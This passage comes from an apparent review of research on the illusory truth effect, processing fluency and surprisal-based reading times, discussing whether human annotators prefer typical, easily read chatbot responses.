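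The illusory truth effect was larger when the first exposure lasted more than five seconds, though this result also weakened when the team filled in the missing data differently. In studies of mere exposure, brief presentations increased liking more than long ones, so the conditions that increase liking may differ from those that increase belief.

Nearly all the evidence comes from people who judged both repeated and new statements. Only five effect sizes come from experiments in which one group judged only repeated statements and another judged only new ones. They average 0.17, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.61, which is too wide to show whether the effect depends on the same people judging both kinds.

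### From one exposure to twenty-seven

Most experiments repeat a statement only once or twice, but people can encounter a popular claim dozens of times. Hassan and Barber tested more repetitions in two online experiments. In the first, 51 people rated how interesting they found 50 trivia statements, which appeared one, three, five, seven or nine times each. A week later they rated the truth of these and 50 new statements on a six-point scale. The second experiment had 57 participants and showed statements up to 27 times.

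| Earlier exposures | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | |
| 5 | 4.49 | |
| 7 | 4.49 | |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | | 4.72 |
| 27 | | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, a single exposure raised truth ratings by 0.62 points, and the next 26 together raised them by 0.61. A logarithmic curve fitted the ratings better than a straight line, much as Zajonc had found for liking. An annotator's ratings should therefore differ most between claims they have never seen and claims they have seen at least once. All the statements in these experiments were true, but other work has found the same effect for true and false statements when people don't know which are which.

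Belief did not fall after many repetitions, unlike liking in the re-examination by Montoya and colleagues. It might fall after more than 27 repetitions, or when readers think someone is trying to persuade them. Thomas Koch and Thomas Zerback had people read a newspaper interview that repeated a claim about microcredit up to seven times. Repetition increased belief in the claim, but it also made readers suspect an attempt at persuasion and trust the speaker less, which counteracted the increase. A chatbot that makes the same point several times in one answer could provoke a similar reaction.

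### Whether knowledge protects

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found that repetition increased belief even in statements that participants had the knowledge to reject. They call this "knowledge neglect". Their statements included some that contradicted common knowledge, such as the claim that the leopard is the fastest land animal, and they checked what each participant knew. Researchers had long assumed that repetition matters only when people don't know the answer.

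Fazio and colleagues then compared two models of how people decide. In the knowledge-first model, a person searches memory for the answer and relies on fluency only if the search fails. In the fluency-first model, the person may accept a statement because it feels easy, and searches memory only if that does not happen. For a false statement, the probability that someone answers "true" is:

Knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

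Fluency first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

K is the probability of retrieving the relevant knowledge, F is the probability of relying on fluency, and G is the probability of guessing "true". Repetition raises F. Suppose that F rises from 0.1 to 0.2, while K is 0.9 and G is 0.5. In the knowledge-first model, people accept a falsehood 5.5% of the time when it is new and 6% when it is repeated. In the fluency-first model, acceptance rises from 14.5% to 24%. The fluency-first model fitted the 2015 data better.

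Anat Shechter and Karl Christoph Klauer challenged this conclusion in *Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025). They found that F and G always appear together in the original knowledge-first model, so different pairs of values give the same predictions and the model has no unique solution. The model also assumed that people recognise falsehoods as easily as truths, although rejecting a falsehood takes an extra step, since a person has to recall the right fact and then notice that the statement conflicts with it. Their repaired model explained seven existing data sets about as well as its rival.

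They also question how well participants in the 2015 study knew the "known" falsehoods. A statement could count as known if only 60% of an earlier group had answered the matching question correctly. In the later check of their own knowledge, participants saw the true and false versions together, which makes the correct answer easier to retrieve than when the false version appears alone.

Shechter and Klauer then ran two experiments to distinguish between the models. In the first, 198 people judged true statements, plausible falsehoods and wildly implausible ones. Repetition had an effect of 0.37 on the true statements, 0.25 on the plausible falsehoods and 0.17 on the implausible ones. The knowledge-first model fitted these results well, and the fluency-first model did not.

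In the second experiment, 126 students in Freiburg saw a hint before each statement. A helpful hint might be that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not, shown just before the claim that a helicopter is an aircraft without an engine. Helpful hints made people much better at telling true statements from false ones, but did not significantly change the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fit the data better than its rival, but this time neither fit well.

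On balance, these experiments favour the view that knowledge usually takes precedence, but they don't show that it gives full protection. Even absurd statements seemed slightly more true after repetition, although Aktepe and Heck (2024), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the illusory truth*, note that earlier results for such statements conflict. Repetition should therefore influence annotators most on subjects they know little about.

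The models also have different implications for choosing between two answers. Schmidt and Heck (2024) explain that in the knowledge-first model, repetition makes people readier to say "true" when they lack knowledge, while the fluency-first model implies that people become worse at telling true from false. If repetition only makes people readier to say "true", two answers built from equally familiar claims should benefit equally, and the annotator's choice should stay the same. Repetition could still change the choice when only one answer makes a familiar claim.

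### Ease, or links in memory

As with liking, the usual explanation is fluency. Repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. They may have learned to do so because ease and truth often go together. When experimenters taught participants that easy statements tended to be false, the participants began to rate repeated statements as less true.

Christian Unkelbach and Sarah Rom proposed a different account, the referential theory, in which a statement activates a person's memories about the things it mentions and seems true to the extent that these memories fit together. Most people already link "student" with "teacher", but not "sailor" with "secretary". Reading a statement that connects a sailor with a secretary creates or strengthens that link, so the statement seems truer the next time. Hassan and Barber treat fluency as a result of such links,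 so the fluency and referential accounts can both be right.

Explanations based on ease of processing and on links in memory make different predictions about contradictions. Someone who has read that a town is in Chile should find it easier to process a sentence that places the same town in Peru, because most of the content is familiar. If ease alone produced belief, that person should also find the second sentence more believable. *Illusory implications* (Mikell and Powell, 2025) reviews an experiment by Unkelbach and Rom in which people responded faster to contradictions of earlier statements than to new statements, yet rated the contradictions as less true. Links in memory explain this better than ease does. However, nobody had warned the participants that the first statements might be false, so they may simply have believed them.

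Mikell and Powell tried to rule this out in three experiments with 1,020 participants, in which the task made clear that the statements could be false. They also used less direct contradictions, such as the false statement that no American astronauts had died since the Challenger explosion in 1986 and the true statement that the space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas in 2003. To see the conflict, a reader has to infer that Columbia had a crew who died. Reading one statement still affected how true people found the other. This suggests that repetition can change what people believe as well as how easy a sentence feels.

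If so, the illusory truth effect only partly supports the claim about annotators. Some of the effect may come from ease of processing, which smooth wording could also produce. But some of it depends on the person having stored the particular content, and a typical style would not produce that part of the effect if the content were new.

*Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* (Stump, Schumacher and colleagues, 2026) used response times to separate the stages at which repetition acts. Its diffusion model treats a decision as noisy evidence that builds up, at a speed called the drift rate, until it reaches a threshold for "true" or "false". The model separately estimates any initial lean towards one answer and the time taken by other steps, such as reading the words and pressing a key.

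In the first experiment, 75 people judged statements ten minutes and one week after seeing them. Repetition increased the drift rate, shortened the time for the other steps and made people lean towards "true". All three effects were weaker after a week. In the second, 81 people read a question and then judged a one-word answer, so the researchers could time the reading separately. People read repeated questions faster and still leaned towards "true", but repetition affected the drift rate only when the analysis included reading time. This suggests that people start weighing the evidence as they read.

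These results indicate that repetition makes a statement easier to take in, makes evidence in its favour build up faster and makes people more inclined to accept it. A single feeling of ease is unlikely to explain all three effects, but the results don't settle the dispute between the accounts, because coherent links in memory could also make the evidence build up faster.

### Truth without repetition

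In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested whether being easy to read makes even new statements seem true, as being easy to see had made new pictures seem prettier. They gave 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements appeared in colours that stood out against the white background, such as red or dark blue, and others in paler colours, such as yellow or light blue. Participants judged the highly visible statements true more often than chance, and the less visible ones true at about the chance rate.

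The effect was small (d = 0.13), and Parks and Toth later found a similar one (d = 0.12). Some researchers think the effect depends on an unexpected change in how easy the text is to read, as when an easily read statement follows several that are hard to read. *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* (Aktepe & Heck, 2024) reports two online studies that tested whether an earlier finding of this kind would replicate. The original experiment alone is not enough to establish this explanation.

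Repetition increases the judged truth of statements more than colour contrast does, as in the study by Vogel and colleagues. This may be because repetition makes statements feel easier than contrast does, rather than because conceptual fluency affects belief more than perceptual fluency does. In the *Peer Review File* for the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, a reviewer objects that nobody has matched the two manipulations for how easy they make a statement feel.

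Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, taught people to associate ease of processing with falsehood, and found this harder to do when the ease came from repetition than when it came from colour contrast. People may trust repetition more as a sign of truth, or repetition may add something besides ease, as the referential theory holds.

Experiments that change conceptual fluency without repeating a statement are closer to an annotator's task. Mikell and Powell cite work in which bringing a concept to mind beforehand made it seem a better answer to a trivia question. How easily people grasp a concept can therefore affect whether they judge it correct, although a one-word answer gives them much less to evaluate than a chatbot's full response.

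## Why easy processing is taken for quality

Easy processing can make a circle look prettier and a claim about an obscure city seem truer. The reason for these effects determines whether an annotator who prefers the smoother of two responses is making a mistake. It also affects when the preference should disappear, for instance whether annotators would drop it once they noticed where the ease came from.

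Psychologists have four main explanations for why people take easy processing as a sign of quality. Ease may be pleasant in itself, or it may be a neutral feeling that people attribute to whatever they are judging. People may interpret ease according to their beliefs about what it means. Or ease may be a fair sign of truth and good workmanship, in which case relying on it is often sensible.

### Ease as a small pleasure

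According to the hedonic marking account, which Winkielman, Schwarz, Fazendeiro and Reber proposed in 2003, easy processing feels good. Reber and colleagues say it might feel good because ease tends to mean that recognition is going well, and that a thing is familiar and so unlikely to do harm. When people judge something, they consult how they feel and mistake the pleasure of ease for a response to the thing itself.

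If this is right, signs of pleasure should appear before anyone gives a rating. In 2001 Winkielman and Cacioppo looked for them with facial electromyography, which uses electrodes to record muscle activity too slight to see. Pictures that were easier to process produced more activity in the muscle that raises the corners of the mouth, but activity in the muscle that draws the brows together did not differ. The change came within three seconds, well before participants made their judgments. A second study, which varied how long the pictures stayed on screen, had the same result.

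Stump, Wüstenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The face of illusory truth*, recorded these muscles while 75 students judged trivia, such as the claim that an ostrich's eyes are bigger than its brain. Half the statements were new and half came from an earlier sorting task. Ten minutes after that task, the frowning muscle was less active for repeated statements than for new ones. The smiling muscle was no more active, and if anything slightly less. The two studies therefore found the effect in different muscles, which the account does not easily explain. The frowning muscle also tightens with mental effort, so the students may have found repeated statements less effort to judge. Stump and colleagues suspect that the muscles responded more to difficulty than to ease.

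Muscle activity also accounts for very little of the effect on belief. After ten minutes, repetition multiplied the odds that people judged a statement true by 2.52, and by 2.46 once the analysis controlled for muscle activity. A week later, repetition no longer affected the muscles but still multiplied the odds by 1.38. Most of the illusory truth effect must therefore arise in some other way, or through feelings that don't show in the face.

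An experiment with music gives the account better support. Winkielman and Fazendeiro repeated their study of words and pictures while playing a new-age piece recorded at half speed. Participants told that the music might influence how easily things came to mind still liked pictures more after a related word than after an unrelated one. The difference disappeared among those told that the music might influence their feelings about the pictures. Reber and colleagues conclude that people base their liking on the pleasant feeling that ease produces, not on the ease itself. Something similar may hold for belief, since in an earlier experiment that Stump and colleagues describe, people who had an irrelevant explanation for any change in their feelings showed a smaller illusory truth effect.

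### Ease credited to the wrong thing

Psychologists in the 1980s mostly assumed that easy processing feels neither good nor bad in itself. Albrecht and Carbon (2014), in *The Fluency Amplification Model*, compare this view to Schachter and Singer's theory of emotion, in which people feel a general arousal and work out from the situation which emotion it must be. On this view, easy processing likewise produces a vague activation, and when people look for its cause, the obvious candidate is the thing in front of them. Psychologists call it misattribution when people take a feeling caused by one thing as information about another.

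In the early 1990s Bornstein and Paul D'Agostino used this idea to explain mere exposure. In their model, repeated contact makes a thing easier to process. The person later notices the ease without knowing where it came from, and mistakes it for liking when asked how much they like the thing. Someone who realises that they have seen the thing before has a better explanation for the ease and gives it less weight, a correction called discounting. The model therefore predicts that awareness of the cause will shrink or remove the effect.

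Discounting would explain Bornstein's larger effects for items perceived without awareness, but the experiments by Van Dessel and colleagues give it no support.

Some findings also challenge the idea of a neutral activation. If the question alone determines what ease seems to mean, the same easy shape should look lighter to people judging lightness and darker to people judging darkness. Mandler and colleagues reported this result in 1987, but Albrecht and Carbon note that a later team could not replicate it. People also gave high-contrast circles low ugliness ratings, which counts against the idea.

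In *Do I really feel it?*, Forster, Fabi and Leder (2015) tested whether thinking about ease removes its influence. They attached electrodes, which recorded nothing, to participants' fingers and claimed to be measuring how easily each person processed a series of blurred line drawings. After each drawing, participants saw either no curve or an invented one that supposedly showed high or low ease. The main analysis covered 55 people who had believed the story. On seven-point scales, they rated drawings followed by a high-ease curve about 0.46 points higher for ease and about 0.2 points higher for liking than drawings followed by a low-ease curve. When a second experiment reversed the meaning of the curves, the difference in liking was about half as large.

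Paying attention to ease clearly did not cancel its effect, but the experiment is a weak test of discounting. People saw from the curves that they had processed a drawing easily, but the experiment gave them no irrelevant reason for that ease, so they had no grounds to discount it. The music experiment did supply such a reason. People who could attribute their ease to the music still relied on that ease, and only those who could attribute their feelings to the music stopped. Forster and colleagues also cite two other studies that failed to find discounting.

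It remains plausible that people sometimes set difficulty aside in the narrower case where its cause is obvious and has nothing to do with the question, as when a printer is low on toner. But the ease of reading a well-worded answer comes from the answer itself, so an annotator who notices the cause would discount the ease only if they also decided that wording should not count.

### What people believe ease to mean

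Suppose two students struggle through the same chapter. One concludes that the author writes badly, and the other that the author is profound. They have different naive theories, which are everyday beliefs about what ease or difficulty means. If these beliefs control the judgment, changing them should reverse the effect of ease or difficulty on it.

Winkielman and Schwarz tested this in 2001 by asking some people to recall four childhood events, which feels easy, and others to recall twelve, which feels hard. The events were emotionally neutral, so recalling more of them gave no direct reason to think better or worse of one's childhood. Each participant was also given one of two theories about memory, either that difficulty recalling childhood means nothing bad happened or that it means something bad did.

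With the reassuring theory, people who had struggled to recall twelve events could judge their childhood more positively than people who had easily recalled four. With the worrying theory, they judged it less positively. The search for twelve events was presumably just as tiresome under either theory, so displeasure alone would have lowered the twelve-event ratings in both cases. Winkielman and colleagues infer that people's beliefs about difficulty can override its unpleasantness.

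The experimenters supplied the beliefs, however, so the result shows only that people can use a naive theory, not that they usually do. People can also learn such a belief from experience, as they did in the experiments that taught them to associate ease with falsehood. Recalling one's own past is, moreover, quite different from reading someone else's prose.

Some evidence suggests that people bring their own theories to such judgments. Winkielman and colleagues cite work in which an easily read font made a product seem less valuable, presumably because buyers took ease as a sign that the product was common. They also report a study of physical effort in which people chose between money and a mug they had to climb stairs to get. More stairs made the mug worth more to some participants and less to others. For others, a little climbing raised its value and a lot lowered it, or the reverse.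 If annotators differ this much in their attitude to difficult reading, a small average preference for easily read text could hide strong preferences in both directions.

### Ease as evidence

Ease of processing may carry real information. Mikell and Powell (2022) give the argument for familiarity in *Does mere exposure to ideas encourage belief in them?* If a claim feels familiar, someone has probably made it before, and people generally try to say true things, so familiarity is a reasonable sign of truth in daily life. It is not a reliable sign in a laboratory quiz, where items come to feel familiar even though they are as likely to be false as true.

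Orchinik, Rand and Bhui (2024), in *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, turn this into a formal model. A source makes a series of statements, drawing each from a stock of possible true and false ones. Its credibility, α, is how many times likelier it is to make any given true statement than any given false one. When the stock is large compared with the number of statements made, the model comes to roughly this:

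odds of truth after n sightings ≈ αⁿ × odds of truth before

If a claim seems 50% likely and its source has an α of 2, one sighting raises the probability to 67%, a second to 80% and a third to 89%. The gains shrink each time, much as they did when Hassan and Barber repeated statements up to 27 times. If α is 1, repetition should make no difference, and if α is 0.5, a single sighting should lower the probability to 33%. Repetition can have an effect only if the source sometimes makes mistakes, because one statement from an infallible source would make the claim certain.

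The full model also explains why new statements lose some credibility. When a reliable source has had many chances to make a claim and never has, that is weak evidence against the claim.

To test the model, the researchers showed nearly 5,000 people 16 news headlines over three rounds and asked whether they would like, comment on or share them. Half the participants saw 12 true headlines and four false ones, and the rest saw four true and 12 false. Everyone then rated their belief in 18 headlines, including six from the earlier set, on a 100-point scale. Repetition raised belief by 0.8 to 3.8 points, and the gap between the two groups was 0.75 to 2.3 points, depending on whether the analysis covered true headlines, false ones or both. According to *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, most people in the mostly false condition showed no illusory truth effect, and some appeared to lower their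 belief in headlines they had seen before.

That is good evidence that people adjust to the quality of their sources, although the average effect in the mostly false condition shrank but did not reverse. A second experiment, with 2,484 people, used statements by Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Participants' trust in the speaker predicted the effect of repetition better than how plausible, interesting or surprising the statements were. The model can also explain the reversed effect that Ye and colleagues found for statements first marked as false.

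Other evidence fits the model less well. Bell and colleagues (2025) showed people product statements in a setting where either 20% or 60% of the material was advertising. Repetition made statements seem truer in both settings, although readers should trust the material less when 60% of it is advertising. The model also assumes that each time a reader sees a statement, the source has chosen again to make it. A second copy of the same newspaper is no further evidence that its front page is accurate, yet people in experiments rate a sentence as truer simply because they have been shown it before.

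The model's main gap for annotators is that it covers repetition but not wording. Extending it to wording requires assuming that good answers read more smoothly than bad ones. This is often true of human writers, since people who understand a subject can usually explain it more clearly. But a language model can word a false answer as smoothly as a true one, so ease of reading may be a much poorer guide to the quality of its answers.

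### When the easy thing is bad

The accounts differ most over unpleasant things. If ease adds a little pleasure to everything, an ugly picture should look slightly better when it is easy to see. Albrecht and Carbon suspected that ease amplifies whatever reaction a thing already produces, which would make the ugly picture look worse. Most earlier experiments had used neutral or mildly pleasant items, so their results could not show which idea was right.

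Their own study used 60 photographs that ranged from very repulsive to very attractive. Before each one, a contour of either that photograph or a different one appeared for seven milliseconds. Thirty-five people then rated how the photograph affected them, from 1 (very negative) to 6 (very positive). A matching contour raised the average rating for the most attractive photographs from 4.99 to 5.08 and lowered it for the most repulsive from 1.68 to 1.60. Across all the photographs, ease of processing had no significant effect.

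Reber and colleagues had explained such results differently in studies of mere exposure. They suggested that repetition might make the content of a nasty picture easier to take in, and that the reaction to this content would then outweigh the pleasure of easy processing. Albrecht and Carbon tested this with 39 new participants by showing the contours for 100 milliseconds, long enough to reveal more of the content. The most attractive pictures again benefited, but the repulsive ones were not rated lower. Albrecht and Carbon took this as evidence against Reber and colleagues' explanation, but it is at least as good a reason to doubt the original result, which rested on a difference of 0.08 points.

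Older studies point towards amplification. In one experiment, repetition made people like paintings they already disliked even less, and in another it made unpleasant words seem more unpleasant. Winkielman and colleagues, who helped found the hedonic account with two earlier papers, now accept that easy processing can make people like something less when it helps them recognise it as bad. For example, a face typical of the category "criminal" is easy to classify, and people rate it worse than an atypical one.

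Smooth wording could work against an answer in the same way. A plainly stated mistake is easier to catch than one buried in a long subordinate clause, and good phrasing doesn't make an insult less offensive. Any preference for typical text should therefore be clearest among acceptable answers. Zhang and colleagues measured it among answers that were all correct, so their estimate may not apply to pairs with one bad answer.

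### When people prefer difficulty

People also choose difficulty, as when they do crosswords, and some enjoy films that leave the plot unresolved. Winkielman and colleagues explain this through goals. Someone looking for a railway platform welcomes whatever provides certainty quickly, but someone reading a detective novel wants to stay uncertain for a while and is disappointed to see the ending coming. In one experiment, people put in an exploratory frame of mind preferred unusual patterns to typical ones, while a control group did not. People who want to feel unique also tend to like things that are harder to process.

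People may also have goals that favor a particular conclusion. A voter may dislike an opponent's clear speech because its clarity might persuade others. Winkielman and colleagues suggest that a message might also feel easier to process when it agrees with the reader's values, but nobody has tested this.

The task can change how easy something is to process. People process an androgynous face easily and like it when they only have to detect faces, but they find it harder to process and like it less when they have to sort faces into male and female. Preferences also depend on what people already know. People who know neither of two faces tend to prefer a blend of them, but people who know both prefer the originals. This is hard to explain by typicality alone, because the blend is closer to the average in both cases. By analogy, an annotator who has read a lot of poetry might find a model's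 most typical poem less appealing than a newcomer would.

The weight α in Zhang and colleagues' equation should therefore vary with the request. A predictable answer serves someone who asks how to reset a router, because they want certainty. But someone who asks for a joke wants a surprise, so an annotator who keeps that aim in mind has reason to prefer the less typical response. A general liking for ease explains the stock joke about coffee less well than it would explain a stock answer about routers.

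### What the accounts imply about an annotator

An annotator might pick the smoother of two explanations of why bread rises, even though the other would have helped the reader just as much. If misattribution is responsible, the annotator has mistaken a feeling produced by the wording for the helpfulness of the content. Asking annotators to judge ease of reading and helpfulness separately might reduce this error, if they can tell the two apart.

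Under hedonic marking, the choice is more like the effect of a passing mood. Easy reading makes the annotator feel slightly better, and the annotator credits the smoother answer for that feeling. This can happen even if the annotator has no opinion about good writing. The music experiment suggests that a warning about ease would do little, but a warning about feelings might help.

If a naive theory explains the preference, the annotator has an opinion about what simple writing shows, perhaps that people who understand baking can explain it simply. A colleague who thinks that technical language shows expertise would choose the more technical answer. Training could change these opinions, so guidelines for annotators could raise or lower the preference without changing how easy the answers are to read.

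The choice could also be a sound inference. Suppose that an annotator knows that one of two answers is wrong but cannot tell which, and that 60% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones read smoothly. When only one of the pair reads smoothly, it will be the correct one 69% of the time, so choosing it is the annotator's best option. This habit does not improve accuracy when both answers are correct, as in the pairs that Zhang and colleagues examined. Annotators could prefer typical text in such pairs because they are still relying on a cue that is generally useful.

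## Surprisal: measuring how hard a text is to read

The first premise of the claim about annotators is that typical text, as measured by a base model's probabilities, is easier to process. Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, have worked on nearly the same question for two decades. Their main tool is surprisal, which converts a word's probability into a measure of how unexpected it is:

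surprisal of a word = −log₂ P(word | the words before it)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. A word with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 0.01 has about 6.6 bits. Each halving of the probability adds one bit. *Interpreting Classical Readability Formulae as Surprisal* (2026) compares surprisal to coin flips, since a word with 10 bits is as unexpected as one particular sequence of 10 flips.

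The surprisal of a sentence is the sum over its words. Here is a short example with invented probabilities:

| Word | Probability | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Yeast | 0.01 | 6.6 |
| makes | 0.125 | 3.0 |
| the | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| dough | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| rise | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The sentence's total surprisal is 14.6 bits, or an average of 2.9 per word. Multiplying the five probabilities gives 1 in 25,600, and the base-2 logarithm of 25,600 is also 14.6. If the sentence ended with "sing" instead, at a probability of 0.001, that word alone would have a surprisal of 10 bits.

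The term log P(y) in Zhang and colleagues' equation is the response's total surprisal with its sign reversed, so a positive α means annotators favour responses with low surprisal. The total grows with every added word, however easy the word is, so reading researchers usually compare texts by their average surprisal per word.

### From probability to reading time

John Hale proposed surprisal theory in 2001, and Roger Levy developed it in 2008. According to the theory, a word is hard to process in proportion to its surprisal. In this account, readers weigh several possible interpretations of a sentence as they read it. Each new word shifts their confidence from some interpretations to others, and the size of that shift equals the word's surprisal.

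A rival view is that readers prepare for likely words, and the effort they save is proportional to the probability of the word that appears. *Prediction in reading*, a review of this research, explains how the two views' predictions differ. Raising a word's probability from 0.05 to 0.1 saves as much effort as raising it from 0.5 to 1 if effort is proportional to surprisal, but only a tenth as much if the saving is proportional to probability.

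Researchers collect reading times in several ways. In self-paced reading, participants press a key to reveal each word, and the computer records the time between presses. In the Maze task, participants choose between the correct next word and a wrong one at every step. In eye tracking, which is closer to ordinary reading, a camera follows the reader's eyes across a page of text and records how long they rest on each word, which words they skip and when they go back. A common measure is gaze duration, the time the eyes spend on a word before leaving it for the first time.

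Surprising words also tend to be long and rare, and either property could slow a reader down. Researchers separate these influences with a regression, which in its simplest form looks like this:

reading time = a + b × length + c × rarity + d × surprisal

The number d is the extra reading time per bit of surprisal for words of the same length and rarity. Most analyses also include the properties of the previous word or two, because difficulty with one word often slows reading of the next. Researchers fit the equation to part of the data, once with the surprisal term and once without, and use both versions to predict the remaining reading times. If the version with surprisal predicts them better, surprisal helps predict reading time beyond what length and rarity predict.

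*Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* (Shain, Meister and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest such test in English. The researchers combined six public datasets with more than 2.2 million reading times, including eye-tracking data from 14 people who read a whole Agatha Christie novel. They computed surprisal with five language models, from simple counts of word sequences to GPT-3. Each model's surprisal improved predictions of reading time, which rose with surprisal in roughly a straight line. Reading times kept rising even for words with a probability below about 2%, where they should level off if preparation for likely words explained the effect. Slightly curved lines fitted almost as well as straight ones, so the exact shape remains uncertain.

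Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) extended the evidence beyond English in *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages*. For each language, including Korean, Turkish, Hebrew and Finnish, between 29 and 54 native speakers read 12 encyclopedia-style articles that translators had matched for content. In every language, each additional bit of surprisal added 2 to 4 milliseconds to gaze duration on a word and up to 2 milliseconds on the next word. An earlier estimate for English was 3.75 milliseconds per bit. At 2 to 4 milliseconds per bit, readers would spend 18 to 36 milliseconds longer on "sing" than on "rise" in the example above, apart from any effect of the words' rarity.

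The linear relationship between surprisal and reading time also fits the equation for typicality bias. In that equation, reward rises linearly with log-probability, while reading time falls linearly with it. If annotators gave the same extra reward for every millisecond saved, their choices would follow the equation, although no one has shown that they do.

### Why larger models fit readers less well

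These results depend on which language model supplies the probabilities. Until about 2022, models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better. This relationship then reversed, as Oh and Linzen (2025) describe in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*. In Shain and colleagues' comparison, for instance, the small version of GPT-2 predicted reading times better than GPT-3, which has over 1,000 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

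Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, compared models of different sizes at different stages of training. For most of them, surprisal fit reading times best after about two billion tokens of training text, and the fit then declined. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on as many as 15 trillion tokens. Lin and Schuler (2025), in *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, found a similar decline across 17 models in how well surprisal predicted brain activity in two sets of scans.

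Oh and Linzen's explanation is that large models have become "superhuman" predictors of text. In the sentence "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo", a large model gives the last word a high probability because the fact appears many times in its training data. Many readers never learned it or have forgotten it. Larger models do give much lower surprisal to proper names than reading times would suggest. A model also has near-perfect access to everything earlier in the text. When a passage repeats word for word, the model's probabilities for the words in the second copy approach 1. People predict the repeated words less accurately, and their reading speeds up less than it would if they remembered every word.

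Several studies have found that restricting a model's access to earlier words improves its fit to reading times. However, *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) reports the opposite for models whose memory of recent words fades as they train. The benefit must therefore depend on how researchers weaken the memory, and forgetting alone does not explain the mismatch between models and reading times.

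Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose that readers' eye movements respond mainly to simple statistics, such as how common a word is and how often it follows the word before it. By these measures, "Tupelo" is surprising whatever the reader knows about Elvis, because it is a rare word that seldom follows "of".

Michaelov and Levy counted word sequences in six collections of text, the largest with trillions of tokens, and compared the resulting surprisal with eye-tracking data. One- and two-word statistics generally correlated best with reading times, and the correlation weakened with each further word of context. They then examined three families of language models at many points in training. The more closely a model's surprisal resembled two-word statistics, the better it correlated with reading times. Across model families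 and two datasets, the correlation between a model's resemblance to two-word statistics and its fit to gaze duration was at least 0.96.

Timing may explain this. Readers usually leave a word within 250 milliseconds, and the brain needs over 100 of those to prepare the eye movement. The reader is probably still working out what the previous word means when the eyes move, so a full understanding of the sentence so far can hardly guide them. Michaelov and Levy argue only that the wider context has little influence on how long the eyes rest on each word of ordinary prose, not that people ignore it. Their first comparison used plain correlations without controlling for word length, which may have favored the one-word statistic because common words tend to be short.

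A third explanation is that larger models become good at predicting rare words, while readers still slow down at them. This is compatible with both of the other explanations, since a model can predict a rare word either from stored facts or from distant context. Overlap between the training data and the test passages is an unlikely cause, because the misfit persists when researchers remove the overlap.

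Evidence from Chinese complicates all these explanations. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, trained models of five sizes on the same 30 billion tokens of Chinese and tested them on three sets of eye-tracking data. Surprisal improved predictions in all three, although two earlier studies had found no reliable effect in Chinese. Larger models did worse on news reports but better on a detective novel, and the largest did worse on encyclopedia passages. Models that more closely resembled simple word statistics fit the data better for the news and encyclopedia texts, but not for the novel. The type of text may matter, although the three datasets also differ in their readers and size.

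The cause of the misfit is therefore unsettled. The practical lesson for annotators is that a large base model may give a high probability to wording that many people find hard. For example, a model trained on thousands of biology texts gives "cerevisiae" a probability close to 1 after "Saccharomyces", while a home baker reading about yeast has to work through the word letter by letter.

### Predictable text that is hard to read

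A whole document can be predictable but hard to understand. In *Glitter*, Černý, Kvapilíková and Cinková (2026) present a tool that displays the surprisal of each word in administrative texts, and they point out that some texts are highly predictable for language models but "incomprehensible for human readers". Official prose relies on stock phrases, which lower its surprisal without making it clearer. The same is probably true of the legalese that confused even attorneys.

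Surprisal also greatly underestimates the difficulty of some sentence structures. Psycholinguists study this with garden-path sentences, which lead the reader towards a wrong interpretation. One example is "The girl fed the lamb was upset because she asked for beef." Most people first think the girl is feeding a lamb. At "was" they have to start again and work out that someone had fed lamb to the girl. Adding "who was" before "fed" removes the problem.

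Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, analysed self-paced reading data from 2,000 people who read such sentences. Under GPT-2, the words at the turning point have about 4 bits more surprisal in the misleading version than in the clear one. At roughly 2 milliseconds per bit, readers should take 8 milliseconds longer on the misleading version, but they take over 300 milliseconds longer.

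Language models may avoid the trap by keeping several interpretations open at once. Timkey and colleagues tested this with models that explicitly track a sentence's grammatical structure, reducing the number of structures the models could keep open from 1,000 to one. The predicted delay grew, but it was still far shorter than readers' actual delay, even when the researchers removed the correct structure. They conclude that readers must be doing something that surprisal does not measure, such as going back to rebuild the sentence.

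Garden-path sentences are rare in edited prose, and probably in chatbot answers too. But ordinary sentences can also make a reader backtrack, such as when several clauses separate a subject from its verb. An annotator who reads a few such sentences in one response may find the response much harder to read than expected from its log-probability.

### Differences between readers and between models

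Readers also differ in what they find hard. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (Hayakawa and Saggion, 2026) looks for these differences in eye-tracking data from people reading English as a second language. Language models compute a prediction in successive stages called layers, and researchers can extract a provisional probability for the next word at each layer. Probabilities from the middle layers often match reading times better than the model's final probabilities do.

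Hayakawa and Saggion used 12 models to compare 276 readers with large English vocabularies to 228 with small ones. When the measure covered only the first look at a word, the best-fitting layers were deeper for the small-vocabulary group in 10 of the 12 models. Deeper layers take in more context, and less proficient readers may rely on context more. But the average shift was only about 2% of a model's depth, and it almost disappeared when the measure included later looks.

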